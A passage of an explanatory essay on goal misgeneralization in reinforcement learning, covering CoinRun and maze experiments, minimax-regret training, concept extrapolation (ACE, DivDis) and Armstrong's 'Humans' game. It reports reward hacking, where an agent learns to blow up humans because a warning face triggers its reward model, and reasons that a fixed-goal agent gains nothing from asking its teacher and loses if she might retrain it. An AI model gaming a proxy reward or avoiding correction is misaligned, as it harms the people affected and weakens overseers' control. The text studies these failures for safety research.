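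A teacher can reduce the risk of the agent learning a proxy by randomly varying as many features of the examples as possible, without having to guess which might become proxies. Experiments with CoinRun and the cheese maze give some idea of how much variation this takes.

### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was in a random place. They tested each agent in levels where the coin was always in a random place, and counted how often it missed the coin and ran to the end. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, this happened about a third as often as when none did. Larger shares reduced the rate further.

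Although 2% is a small share, it is not a small number of examples. Out of 100,000 training levels, it comes to about 2,000.

Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of every level, instead of moving it anywhere in a few levels. On average over ten training runs, the resulting agents collected coins anywhere in the level. So the training examples don't have to cover every position the agent will encounter later. In this game, it was enough to weaken the link between the coin and the end of the level.

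The cheese maze needed more variation. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, possibly because heading for the corner is still a good way to find cheese placed near it. So a teacher cannot assume that 2% of levels, or 20% of the range, will be enough for her own task.

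### From average score to greatest regret

Examples that distinguish the goal from its proxy barely affect the average score if they are rare, so ordinary training may still teach the agent the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent on the situations where it falls furthest short of the best possible score.

This shortfall is called *regret*. If $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected score of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under the intended reward $R$, then the regret is

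$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

Suppose the yellow-ball robot scores 1 for fetching the ball and 0 otherwise, and each attempt ends when it lifts something. It has learned to fetch the nearest yellow object, and it trains in three kinds of room:

| Room | Share of training | Best possible score | Robot's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One yellow object, a ball | 98.5% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
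| Yellow cube nearby, yellow ball farther away | 0.5% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Yellow ball locked in a cupboard | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best possible average is 0.99 and the robot's average is 0.985, so if training stops within 0.01 of the best, it can stop here. More generally, if the robot goes to the ball in a fraction $p$ of the cube rooms, its average falls short of the best by $0.005(1-p)$. This is within the margin for every $p$, including zero, so ordinary training can stop whatever the value of $p$.

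The alternative is to choose the policy whose greatest regret is as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\theta}\,G^R(\pi;\theta).$$

This rule, *minimax regret*, comes from decision theory. The robot's regret is greatest in the cube rooms, where it is $1-p$ no matter how rare those rooms are. The smallest possible value is 0, so staying within 0.01 of that now requires $p \ge 0.99$. If half the rooms contain cubes after deployment, a robot that always fetches the cube there loses 0.5 points on average, while one trained to this standard loses at most 0.005.

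The rule uses regret instead of low scores because of cases like the locked cupboard. A program that looked for the lowest-scoring rooms would choose locked rooms as readily as cube rooms, although the robot can learn nothing from a locked room. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried selecting for low scores in one of their maze environments, mazes with unreachable cheese made up about 80% of the program's collection in most runs, compared with about 18% of the ordinary training mazes. The agents did badly even in ordinary mazes. Regret avoids this problem because it is zero wherever no policy could have scored.

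### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem is that if a policy's maximum regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable, its average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mixture of levels the agent encounters after deployment. This holds regardless of the share of distinguishing levels in the original training distribution.

If the agent can see everything relevant about a level, then some policy is optimal in every level, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy whose maximum regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and therefore an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ over any mixture of levels. Conversely, a policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best on every mixture must have a maximum regret within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum.

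The guarantee requires that the levels encountered after deployment belong to the set the search can choose from, that the reward be correct in all of them, and that training get close to minimax regret. The search for high-regret levels can be imperfect. If it finds levels whose regret is within $\delta$ of the greatest, the guarantee weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + \delta$.

The agent must also be able to tell which level it is in. Suppose the ball is in one of two identical closed boxes and the robot may open only one. Any strategy has a regret of at least 0.5 in one of the two arrangements. A robot that picks a box at random therefore achieves the lowest possible maximum regret, even if it also fetches the cube in half of the cube rooms, since its regret there is at most 0.5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term to their bound for such cases and note that a refined version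 of the rule can handle them.

### Three mouse mazes

To test the idea, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three environments in which a mouse moves through a grid of 13 by 13 squares. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top left corner during training, and the proxy is to go to that corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish. The third is a version of keys and chests, with three keys and ten chests in most training levels and ten keys and three chests in the test. The share of training levels that distinguished the goal from the proxy ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

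They compared ordinary training on randomly sampled levels with two existing methods that favour high-regret levels. Prioritised level replay (PLR) samples levels at random, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest regret to train on again. PLR can only reuse levels that have already come up, while ACCEL also makes altered copies of the levels it has kept, for instance by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, ACCEL could make more distinguishing levels by altering existing ones, but it could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

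Both methods require an estimate of the best possible score in each level, or its exact value. The practical estimate is the highest score the agent has achieved there. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the exact best score with a maze-solving algorithm, but such a calculation would rarely be possible in a realistic task.

With random sampling, agents pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in the corner maze and in keys and chests, and about 1% in the dish maze. The agents that pursued the proxy still did well in ordinary levels and were good at reaching the proxy in distinguishing ones, so they were capable but had learned the wrong goal.

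The regret-based methods usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner maze, all of them worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with even fewer. ACCEL with exact best scores was robust in all three environments at every share above zero, including one level in 100,000. As the theory predicts, the methods did this by selecting distinguishing levels much more often than random sampling would.

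The dish maze also shows that this approach can counteract a learner's inductive bias. The researchers had made the dish easier to learn by showing its position in six input channels and the cheese's in only one. With one channel for each, even random sampling was fairly robust. Adding channels for the dish made random sampling much more likely to fail, but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

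A training run in the first two mazes took about 80 minutes with the regret-based methods, instead of 40. But the extra computing time does not explain their advantage. In the dish maze, the researchers continued random sampling for 1.5 billion steps instead of 200 million. Random sampling eventually worked when one level in 1,000 separated the goal from its proxy. When fewer levels did, it still did worse than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million steps.

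### Where the method failed

The clearest failure was in keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than random sampling when it used the practical estimate of regret. The estimate depends on the agent having done well in a level at least once, but in levels with few chests the agent was unlikely to do so by chance. Its best score so far in those levels was therefore too low, which made the estimated regret too low and led the search to favour the wrong levels. ACCEL's ability to copy and alter levels seems to have made this worse.

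This weakness is serious because the method is meant to find an agent's mistakes, yet it can miss one that the agent makes every time. If the robot has always fetched the cube in a certain room, its best score there is 0 and its estimated regret is also 0. The search then gives that room no priority, although the true regret is 1. Some random exploration can solve this in a simple maze, but in a long task the agent may never come across the right behaviour by accident.

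The other failures happened because distinguishing levels were too rare. Every method except ACCEL with exact scores stopped working in at least one environment when the share of these levels fell too low. When the researchers tested agents from the corner maze on 122 cheese positions in the same layout, some that had seemed successful missed the cheese in particular places.

### What the generator and the reward must provide

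No method of selecting levels can help if the available levels never separate the goal from the proxy. When no training levels separated them, ACCEL succeeded only after the researchers let its changes to levels create some that did, for instance by moving the cheese to a random square. This worked well, but someone first had to decide that the cheese's position could vary. If a program that generates rooms for the yellow-ball robot can colour only balls yellow, no search through those rooms will find a yellow cube.

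The overlooked attribute is therefore still a problem, but a smaller one, because the teacher doesn't have to guess which attribute the robot will use as a proxy or how often to vary it. She still has to make it possible for that attribute to vary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest using simulators and learned models of the world to produce varied situations. They also expect the approach to improve as AI becomes more capable, because a more capable search should be better at finding or creating rare situations in which the agent fails.

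However, mistakes in the reward could do more harm here than in ordinary training, and a better search would not correct them. In a room with only the orange that the teacher mistakes for a yellow ball, a robot that rightly leaves it alone scores 0, although she would have given it 1 for fetching the orange. Its regret appears to be 1, so the search would select more rooms like this and train the robot to fetch oranges. If such rooms were rare, random sampling would have much less of this effect. Before using the method, the teacher should check her scoring by hand in the rooms with the highest regret, since these will most influence what the robot learns.

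Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain in rare situations instead of trusting the reward there. They note that if no situation that separates the goal from its proxies is available before deployment, a different approach may be necessary, such as an agent that recognises when it is in an unfamiliar situation and asks an expert what to do.

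## Letting the agent list the possible goals and ask which is meant

If a teacher has no distinguishing examples to train on, the agent may still meet some after deployment. Sooner or later, the yellow-ball robot will see a yellow cube. Even without a reward or a label, the cube is informative, because it shows that an object can be yellow without being a ball. Stuart Armstrong's concept extrapolation turns this kind of observation into a procedure. For the robot, it would go like this:

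1. **Learn from labelled examples.** In every training room, the object that earned a reward was both yellow and a ball.
2. **Observe new situations without labels.** The robot looks round new rooms, and nobody tells it which objects count.
3. **Notice which features have come apart.** Some rooms contain yellow cubes, and others contain red balls.
4. **Form a candidate goal for each feature.** The examples could have meant "yellow things" or "balls".
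5. **Act cautiously or ask.** The robot can fetch something that satisfies both candidates, or ask the teacher which one she meant.

Ordinary training, by contrast, settles on one rule and never reconsiders what the examples meant.

### Why unlabelled examples decide the candidates

The robot cannot list every goal that fits its training, since even four attributes left 16,384 rules. Armstrong's stacked digits show how unlabelled examples shorten the list. Each picture has one handwritten digit above another. Two zeros have the label "zero", and two ones have the label "one". A classifier could tell the two apart by the top digit, the bottom digit or any single curve of either.

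Suppose the unlabelled pictures include a zero above a one and a one above a zero. The top and bottom digits now vary separately, but the curves within each digit still appear together, so there is no need to choose between those curves. If the new pictures instead joined the left half of a zero to the right half of a one, the halves would be the useful features. Armstrong says on AXRP that the unlabelled data show which features can separate and which do not. He says this insight came from building an image classifier, not from his theory.

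Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) make the idea exact in *Diversify and Disambiguate* by treating two rules as the same if they give the same answer on every unlabelled example. If a rule for the stacked digits treats all pictures of a kind alike, it only has to give a yes-or-no answer for two new kinds of picture, so there are $2^2 = 4$ possible rules. One goes by the top digit and another by the bottom digit. The other two are "one if either digit is a one" and "one only if both are". People rarely think of the last two, and Armstrong acknowledges that stopping at two candidates is a human judgement about which features are important.

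His other example uses pictures of faces. Every smiling face has the word "happy" written across it, every unsmiling face has the word "sad", and an AI earns more reward for the happy pictures. Later, the AI becomes able to change the text on the pictures it produces, so it can put "happy" on an unsmiling face. The AI should then form two candidate goals, one based on the expression and one based on the text. Either could be right, because its designers might have wanted a program that recognizes emotions or one that reads words. The AI could find out which they meant by asking them one question about an unsmiling face marked "happy".

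Armstrong offers this as a toy version of wireheading, in which the text stands for the reward signal. It is an easy version because anyone can see that the word and the face disagree. A rater would find it harder to tell that a miserable person was only acting happy.

Leask, Armstrong and Gorman tried the method on the old tank-detector story in their post *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*. They trained an image classifier on tanks photographed on bright days and forests photographed on dark days, and it learned to go by brightness. Their algorithm then used unlabelled photographs, in which brightness was a less reliable clue, to find a second classifier that also fit the original labels. To find out what each classifier was detecting, the researchers looked at the photographs on which the two disagreed most. One pair was enough to show that the second classifier was detecting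 tanks. The post shows its results as rows of pictures without accuracy figures, and it leaves the details of the algorithm to a later paper.

### The ACE agent in CoinRun

In 2023, Armstrong and colleagues applied the approach to CoinRun with an agent named ACE, after their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. The agent first trained on levels with the coin at the far right, where it learned which situations earned a reward. It learned from pairs of consecutive screen images, which showed movement, with a grey bar at the top to encode its action.

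The agent then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any rewards. It moved mainly to the right and saved the images from the first 50 time steps of each level. The algorithm compared these images with those from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

The researchers tested two ways of using these candidates. A cautious version, which they call "prudent", maximised the average of the two. The other showed a person two images, each scoring highly under a different candidate, and the person picked the one with the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new kind of level, using the chosen candidate to calculate its own rewards.

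| Agent | What it received from the new kind of level | Levels in which it got the coin | Margin over the crude player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude player that moves right at random | Nothing | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | Nothing | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Cautious ACE agent | Images without rewards | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE agent with one question | Images without rewards, and one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

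With 50,000 test levels, chance differences between levels would move each figure by only about 0.2 points. But the paper gives one figure per agent and mentions no repeated training runs, so the results could vary by more than that between random seeds.

The paper describes the last result as more than a fourfold improvement on the standard agent. That figure compares their margins over the crude player, which were 16.20 points for the ACE agent and 3.63 for the standard one. The standard agent got the coin in 59 levels in 100, and the best ACE agent in 72. The paper doesn't compare the ACE agent with one trained on the true reward in the same levels, so we cannot tell how many of its failures were due to monsters and lava and how many to an imperfect goal.

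The agent's behaviour is more convincing. In the level where the standard agent jumps against the right-hand wall forever, the ACE agent turns back and gets the coin. In another level, where the coin is close to some monsters, the standard agent stays on the left, but the ACE agent jumps straight to the coin.

According to the paper's abstract, ACE uses no new reward information in the new environment. This is true of the cautious agent, but the agent that scored 71.70% did receive one bit of information, when a person chose between two images to tell it which reward was right.

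The largest gap is the algorithm, which the paper calls proprietary. The paper says that ACE uses unlabelled data and "diversification", which means training several models that explain the same data differently, and that it works with any type of model. It does not explain how ACE forms its candidates or why ACE produced exactly two, so other researchers cannot reproduce the experiment from the paper. The missing step is also the hardest one, because once an agent has a reward function for getting the coin, teaching it to get the coin is ordinary reinforcement learning.

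### How a published method forms its candidates

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, makes it possible to see how such an algorithm can work. It classifies pictures instead of controlling an agent. Suppose the labelled photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier could go by the animal or by the background. DivDis trains one network with two or more *heads*, final parts that each give their own answer. All of the heads have to be right about the labelled photographs. On unlabelled photographs, which include cows on sand, training pushes the heads to give unrelated answers. It minimises

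$$\sum_i L_{\text{fit}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i L_{\text{reg}}(f_i).$$

$L_{\text{fit}}(f_i)$ measures the errors of head $f_i$ on the labelled examples. $I(f_i, f_j)$ is the *mutual information* between two heads on the unlabelled examples, or how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. The last term discourages a head from giving nearly all the unlabelled examples the same label, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights.

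The stacked digits show why the method uses mutual information rather than just disagreement. Suppose the unlabelled pictures contain all four combinations of zero and one equally often. If both heads go by the top digit, each answer reveals the other, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the second head always gave the opposite answer to the first, the two would disagree on every picture, but the second would still be using the top digit, and the mutual information would still be 1 bit. If one head uses the top digit and the other uses the bottom digit, the mutual information is 0.

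To choose between the heads, DivDis finds the unlabelled pictures on which they disagree most and has a person label a few. It then keeps the head that labels the most of these correctly. A person can also choose without labelling more pictures, by looking at a map of which part of a picture each head responds to.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. In the labelled set, every waterbird was in front of water and every landbird in front of land. They measured each classifier's accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis scored 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of networks trained separately, which both tend to learn the same easy feature. With four labels from the new setting, DivDis did better than two other methods did with 128. In a test that paired handwritten digits with photographs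 of cars and trucks, one label was enough to choose the better head.

It did less well on a set of celebrity portraits, where its accuracy for the worst group was only 55%. An existing method reached 81% when its developers could tune it using group labels.

### When the new examples come in the wrong proportions

DivDis works best when the unlabelled examples contain the right mixture of cases. If they all showed either a zero above a one or a one above a zero, each digit would determine the other, so DivDis would penalise the pair of candidates that people have in mind.

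Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied this problem independently in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, comparing DivDis with D-BAT, a similar method that rewards outright disagreement. DivDis did best when the misleading feature agreed with the true label in half of the unlabelled examples, and D-BAT did best when it never agreed. Each method's accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the proportion moved away from its best value.

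Scores also fell by up to 20 points with the second-best combination of network design and earlier training instead of the best. Benoit and colleagues could even choose unlabelled data with which one design learned the intended feature and another did no better than guessing, then reverse the result with different data. Asking for more than two candidates did not help meaningfully. These figures are a best case for the methods, because the researchers assumed that someone would always choose the best candidate on the list.

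This is hard in practice for the yellow-ball teacher. To know whether her unlabelled rooms have the right proportion of yellow cubes, she must already know that colour and shape are the features to count. If she knew that, she could put a yellow cube in the training rooms. The approach is still useful when she can easily collect varied rooms but can't label them all, though the robot's list of candidate goals may leave out the one she meant.

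### Can the agent tell when to ask?

Instead of listing possible goals, an agent could ask for help whenever it is unsure what to do. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in the game CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent in ordinary levels and an expert agent in levels with randomly placed coins. The first agent then played 1,000 levels like the expert's, and whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next action.

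Asking always improved the agent's results, but it usually asked too late. When the researchers had it ask whenever it was unsure which action to take, it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after passing the coin, and rarely when it reached the coin in the middle of a level. Asking at random moments worked better. Asking when a program detected anomalies in the agent's internal activity worked only about as well as asking at random.

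To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs on the new levels to decide when to ask. A real agent would not have this training, but the programs were meant to show what was possible. The one given the screen asked at 11.4% of time steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The one given only the first agent's internal activity asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1% of time steps) than when it was not (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were. The researchers conclude that the first agent's internal activity probably does not represent the coin at all.

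This fits the earlier finding that the coin made no difference to a CoinRun agent's estimates of future reward. It also means that the third step of concept extrapolation can fail at the outset, because an agent that has stopped keeping track of coins cannot notice that the coin is no longer at the end of the level. ACE avoids this by using images of the levels. But the result may not apply to every agent. The researchers took the internal activity from a late layer of the network, so earlier layers may contain more, and the cheese-maze agent studied by Mini and colleagues did keep track of its cheese.

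Being told by a person that the goal is the coin is also more useful to the agent than being given an action by the expert, because the answer applies to every later level, while the action only shows the agent what to do at that moment.

### Whether to act or ask

Suppose the yellow-ball robot has two candidate goals, "yellow things" with probability 0.6 and "balls" with probability 0.4. Fetching the right object scores 1, and fetching the wrong one scores 0. A yellow cube and a red ball are nearby. A yellow ball is at the far end of the building, and going there subtracts 0.3 from the score. Asking the teacher subtracts $c$.

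| Option | If she meant yellow things (0.6) | If she meant balls (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the yellow cube | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Fetch the red ball | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Fetch the distant yellow ball | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Ask, then fetch the right nearby object | $1 - c$ | $1 - c$ | $1 - c$ |

If the robot doesn't ask, its best choice is the distant yellow ball, even though the ball isn't the best choice under either candidate goal. If the ball weren't there, the robot would take the cube, with an expected value of 0.6, and asking would be worthwhile if the penalty for it were less than 0.4. With the ball available, that penalty has to be less than 0.3.

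With only the two nearby objects, the value of an answer is the probability that the more likely candidate is wrong. If "yellow things" had a probability of 0.95, an answer would be worth 0.05. An answer is worth more if the robot can reuse it. A question with a penalty of 2 isn't worth asking for one room, but if the teacher's answer gains 0.4 in each room, the total gain equals the penalty after five rooms.

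Mistakes may also do harm. Suppose that fetching the wrong object costs $L$, perhaps because it is fragile. The cube is then worth $0.6 - 0.4L$. If only the nearby objects are available, asking beats taking the cube when

$$c < 0.4 + 0.4L.$$

With $L = 1$, the robot should ask as long as asking lowers its reward by no more than 0.8. Once $L$ passes 1.5, taking the cube has a negative expected value, so the alternative to asking is to leave both objects alone, and the limit rises to 1. With $L = 10$, taking the cube on a 60% guess has an expected value of $-3.4$. The distant yellow ball is still worth 0.7, however large the penalty, because it satisfies both candidate goals.

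All of this assumes that the list of candidates is complete, and here it isn't. The teacher of the yellow-ball robot meant "yellow balls", but the list has only "yellow things" and "balls". Suppose this third goal has a probability of 0.2, which leaves 0.48 for yellow things and 0.32 for balls. If she meant yellow balls and the robot asks her to choose between the other two, it will fetch a wrong object whichever she picks. With a penalty of 10 and only the nearby objects available, the true value of asking this question is $0.8 - 0.2 \times 10 = -1.2$, before the cost of the question. If she can answer "neither" and the robot then does nothing, the value is 0.8. A system like ACE, which shows a person two images and asks which is right, should also accept "neither" as an answer.

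### Mixing the candidates

When no one is available to answer, the agent has to act on the whole list. In the four-post series *If I were a well-intentioned AI* (2020), Armstrong asks how far an AI could solve such problems itself if it meant well but did not know exactly what its designers wanted. In the second post, *If I were a well-intentioned AI... II* (2020), the AI has learned to go through a maze to a red door. In its new maze, the only door is blue and the only red thing is a window.

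The reward may have been for reaching a door or for reaching a red object. A reward for red doors also fits, but the AI can ignore it because this maze has none. So it should visit both the blue door and the red window, starting with whichever is better given the layout and the probabilities. Every training episode ended when the AI reached the door, so the reward might instead have been for each turn spent there. If the episode continues after the AI has visited both places, only these less likely per-turn rewards still matter, and the AI should wait at whichever place it expects to earn more of them. Armstrong adds that if the AI could ask for clarification, it should be willing to give up some reward for the answer.

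An AI that cannot do everything has to divide its effort, and then the way it combines the candidates matters. Suppose a share $x$ of its time goes to yellow things and the rest to balls. If each candidate's value rises in proportion to the time spent on it, the average is

$$0.6x + 0.4(1 - x),$$

which is greatest at $x = 1$. The AI would spend all its time on yellow things and ignore a goal that has a 40% chance of being the right one. If each candidate instead has diminishing returns, so that its value rises with the logarithm of the time, the AI maximises

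$$0.6 \log x + 0.4 \log(1 - x),$$

which is greatest at $x = 0.6$. Neither goal gets nothing. On AXRP, Armstrong suggests adding logarithms as one way of being conservative, on the grounds that human preferences usually have diminishing returns.

The second post lists conditions under which an AI could safely pursue such a mixture without the *Goodhart effect*, in which pushing hard on a proxy destroys its connection with the real goal:

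- The AI weighs all the candidates by their probability instead of following the likeliest one.
- An ideal reward function is among the candidates, and the AI doesn't give it an unfairly low probability.
- The candidates are on comparable scales. Otherwise, one that pays 100 points for each object would drown out one that pays a single point.
- If the ideal reward has diminishing returns, the AI takes this into account.

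The second condition, that the right goal is already on the list, is the hardest to meet. DivDis and ACE are designed to meet it. If the right goal is missing, carefully weighting the others cannot make up for it.

Mixing also fails when candidates are direct opposites. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gives the example of an AI that has learned to keep a bank balance high. Its owner may always want a high balance, or may want a high one only until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one after that. After that point, no balance is good under both candidates. Armstrong agrees that conservative mixing does not work for strictly opposed values and calls it a placeholder for a fuller method. But he would ignore a candidate that reverses for no reason, as people ignore "grue", unless the owner's behaviour gave some sign of it.

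Dismissing far-fetched reversals is reasonable for bank balances, but the AI's inductive bias then determines which reversals count as far-fetched. The AI gains most from asking when two opposite goals are both plausible, because a compromise would satisfy neither.

### Would a capable agent do this anyway?

An agent that could do scientific research would already need many of these abilities. *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)* argues that such an agent must hold several conflicting hypotheses, design safe experiments that use few resources to choose between them, and recognise where a model stops being reliable. If it saw a coin in the middle of a CoinRun level, it would realise that its rewards could have been for getting the coin or for reaching the end, and find out which. According to the essay, it would also avoid actions whose results it could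 not confidently judge by human preferences, and study those preferences so that it could safely do more. On this view, concept extrapolation needs no special algorithm, because an agent that couldn't do it would be too limited to be very dangerous.

More capable agents will probably be better at listing what a teacher might have meant, as the essay argues. But the essay considers only "value learners", agents that already try to learn what people prefer and act on it. It predicts disaster for a capable agent with a fixed goal written by humans. An agent can know what the teacher meant without pursuing it, as with Yudkowsky's molecular smileys.

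The value of asking depends on whether the robot is uncertain about its own goal or only about what its teacher meant. Suppose training has given the robot the fixed goal of fetching yellow things. It may still work out that there is a 40% chance its teacher meant balls. But under its own goal, the cube is worth 1 whatever she says, so her answer is worth nothing to it and it should not give up even a little reward to ask. If she might respond by taking away the cube or retraining the robot, asking has negative value. For a robot that is uncertain about its own goal, the same 40% chance makes her answer worth 0.4.

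So the designers have to connect the list of candidates to what the agent pursues. In ACE, they used the candidate the person chose as the reward for the next stage of training. A more capable agent might draw up a much better list than ACE did, but without such a connection it would have no reason to act on the list.

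## Detecting and correcting a wrong goal after training

The ACE agent relied on a person to choose between its candidate goals. In 2026, Stuart Armstrong tested whether a simpler agent could detect from its own behaviour that it had probably learned the wrong goal, and correct it without any new labels. The agent succeeded in a small video game, but a reader who reran the code found that the correction had changed its behaviour without removing the underlying mistake.

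### The game

In Armstrong's game, "Humans", people fleeing danger enter the screen from the left, and the player has to get them off the right-hand side. Obstacles block the way, and anyone who stays on the screen too long dies. The player has two commands. Pressing "d" makes the rightmost human drill into the obstacle just ahead. Pressing "e" makes that human explode, which clears nearby obstacles but kills the human and anyone close by. A large yellow frowning face then appears to remind the player that this was a mistake.

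The true reward, $R$, is the number of humans who walk off to the right. A yellow score bar at the top of the screen grows each time one does. The drill needs a moment to recover after each use, so the best policy is to drill whenever a human reaches an obstacle, but pressing "d" all the time is almost as good.

The agent learns its reward from human play instead of receiving $R$ directly. A person plays several rounds, drilling efficiently, and labels each rescue as an increase in reward. A reward model trains on the ten frames before and the ten frames after each rescue, and learns to recognise when the reward goes up. A second learner then plays the game and earns a reward whenever the model detects an increase. Nobody tells the agent which features of the screen matter, and the method does not assume that the agent understands what is happening there.

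### How a warning became a reward

The reward model was almost perfectly accurate on examples held back from its training, but it had mostly learned to detect the yellow score bar growing. Armstrong showed this with altered frames. The model responded much more often when the bar grew and nobody left the screen than when a human left and the bar stayed still. A growing bar is much simpler to detect than a person walking off the screen, so a learner with a simplicity bias would be expected to favor it.

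The mistake did not affect the model's results on the held-out examples, because the bar grew at every rescue. But the frowning face covered the score bar with a large patch of yellow, and the model responded more strongly to this than to a real rescue. Armstrong trained the model several times. The face triggered a reward every time, while the explosion itself did so in only some of the runs. The playing agent soon learned to press "e" constantly and blow up one human after another, which was also much easier than saving them.

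*Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the general problem that a reward function can be accurate on its training distribution and still lead to bad behaviour, because optimising a policy against it changes the distribution. Here, the person who supplied the examples had played by drilling. The agent was trained to maximise the reward model's score, and it reached scenes that the person's examples had not trained the model to score correctly.

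Every label was correct, so the error began when the reward model misgeneralised from them. The agent then did what that model rewarded, so more practice at the game would only have made it better at blowing people up.

### Noticing that success looks different

The agent has no access to $R$, so it cannot check its score against the number of humans saved. But it has the labelled examples, and it can treat the successes among them as genuine. Armstrong's detection step compares these successes with the scenes that the agent's policy produces and the reward model scores highly. If the model has learned the right goal, the two sets should look similar. In this case, the labelled successes showed humans walking off to the right, while the agent's high-scoring scenes showed explosions and frowning faces.

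To make the comparison automatic, Armstrong trained a classifier to tell the agent's high-scoring scenes from the person's. A good classifier can find some difference between almost any two sets of pictures, so he also needed a measure of ordinary variation. He split each set into levels 0 to 9 and levels 10 to 19, which gave four groups of around 400 images. The classifier learned to separate the agent's scenes from the person's during its first pass through the data, but took longer to separate the earlier levels from the later ones. So the agent's successes differed more from the person's than the earlier levels did from the later ones.

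That is a reason to suspect an error, but it doesn't prove one. The agent might have found an unexpected way to earn more of the true reward, or something irrelevant might have changed. If the yellow-ball teacher repainted her rooms, a classifier would separate the new pictures from the old ones even if the robot were still fetching yellow balls. Armstrong acknowledges that a general method would need something more advanced than checking whether a classifier can tell two sets apart.

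The test can also miss an error. An AI trained on videos of happy people might produce videos of people acting happy, and these could look just like its training examples. The "Humans" agent's mistake was easy to notice because it put a giant yellow face on the screen.

Armstrong has suggested elsewhere that a candidate goal suddenly becoming very easy to achieve is another warning sign. The exploding agent showed this sign too. But a real improvement in strategy also makes a goal easier to achieve, so this sign is ambiguous in the same way as the first.

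### Retraining as if the suspect scenes were bad

At this point the agent could show a person both kinds of scene and ask whether both deserve a high reward. Armstrong wanted to see how far it could get without asking. Call the original reward model $R_p$, for proxy. The agent goes through these steps:

1. It collects the scenes that $R_p$ scored highly during its own play.
2. It adds them to the original training data, labelled as low reward.
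3. It trains a new reward model, $R_c$ (for corrected), on the combined data.
4. It trains a new policy to maximise $R_c$.
5. It compares the high-scoring scenes from this policy with the successes in the original data.

The new model represents what the reward would be if the old one were wrong. Its best policy was to press "d" all the time, which is close to the best policy for the true reward. When the agent repeated the comparison, it could not easily distinguish the new policy's high-scoring scenes from the person's.

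The second comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. The agent trained $R_c$ to give high scores to the person's successes and low scores to the unfamiliar scenes that had aroused suspicion. A policy that maximises such a model will tend to produce familiar scenes, whether or not the unfamiliar ones were bad. Passing the test therefore shows that $R_c$ leads to behaviour like that in the examples, but not that $R_p$ was wrong. Armstrong says only that $R_p$ is a hack "of some sort, good or bad".

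### Choosing between two reward functions

The agent now has two reward functions, either of which could be right. It could adopt $R_c$, which works in this game. To allow for both, it has to combine them, but some of the combinations Armstrong tried got nearly everyone killed.

He first put the two rewards on the same scale by comparing each with the most the agent could earn under it. He then tried two cautious rules, one that maximises the lower of the two rewards in each situation and the other over a whole episode. He also tried averaging the rewards with equal weights, with double weight on $R_p$, and with double weight on $R_c$.

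A small calculation shows why the results differed so much. Suppose constant exploding earns the full score of 1 under $R_p$ and 0 under $R_c$, while constant drilling earns 1 under $R_c$ and 0.2 under $R_p$, because the bar grows when humans escape. The scores in this table follow from those invented figures, and the last column gives Armstrong's results.

| How the agent combines the rewards | Score for exploding | Score for drilling | Result in the game |
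|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the lower of the two | 0 | 0.20 | Saved the humans in almost every case |
| Average with double weight on $R_c$ | 0.33 | 0.73 | Almost as good |
| Average with equal weights | 0.50 | 0.60 | In between, and unstable |
| Average with double weight on $R_p$ | 0.67 | 0.47 | Disastrous |

With equal weights, the two policies score similarly, although one saves the humans and the other kills them. Small differences between training runs can then determine which policy the agent learns. Armstrong's equal-weight agents varied widely, which he attributes to the tension between exploding everyone and saving everyone.

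More generally, let $w$ be the weight on $R_p$ and $q$ the score that drilling earns under it. Drilling has the higher average when

$$wq + (1 - w) > w, \quad\text{or}\quad w < \frac{1}{2 - q}.$$

For any $q$ between 0 and 0.5, the limit lies between one half and two thirds, so the table would show the same pattern. The safety of the average therefore depends on the weight, and the agent has no good way to choose one. The classifier flagged the scenes that $R_p$ led to as strange, but this doesn't give the agent a probability that $R_p$ is wrong.

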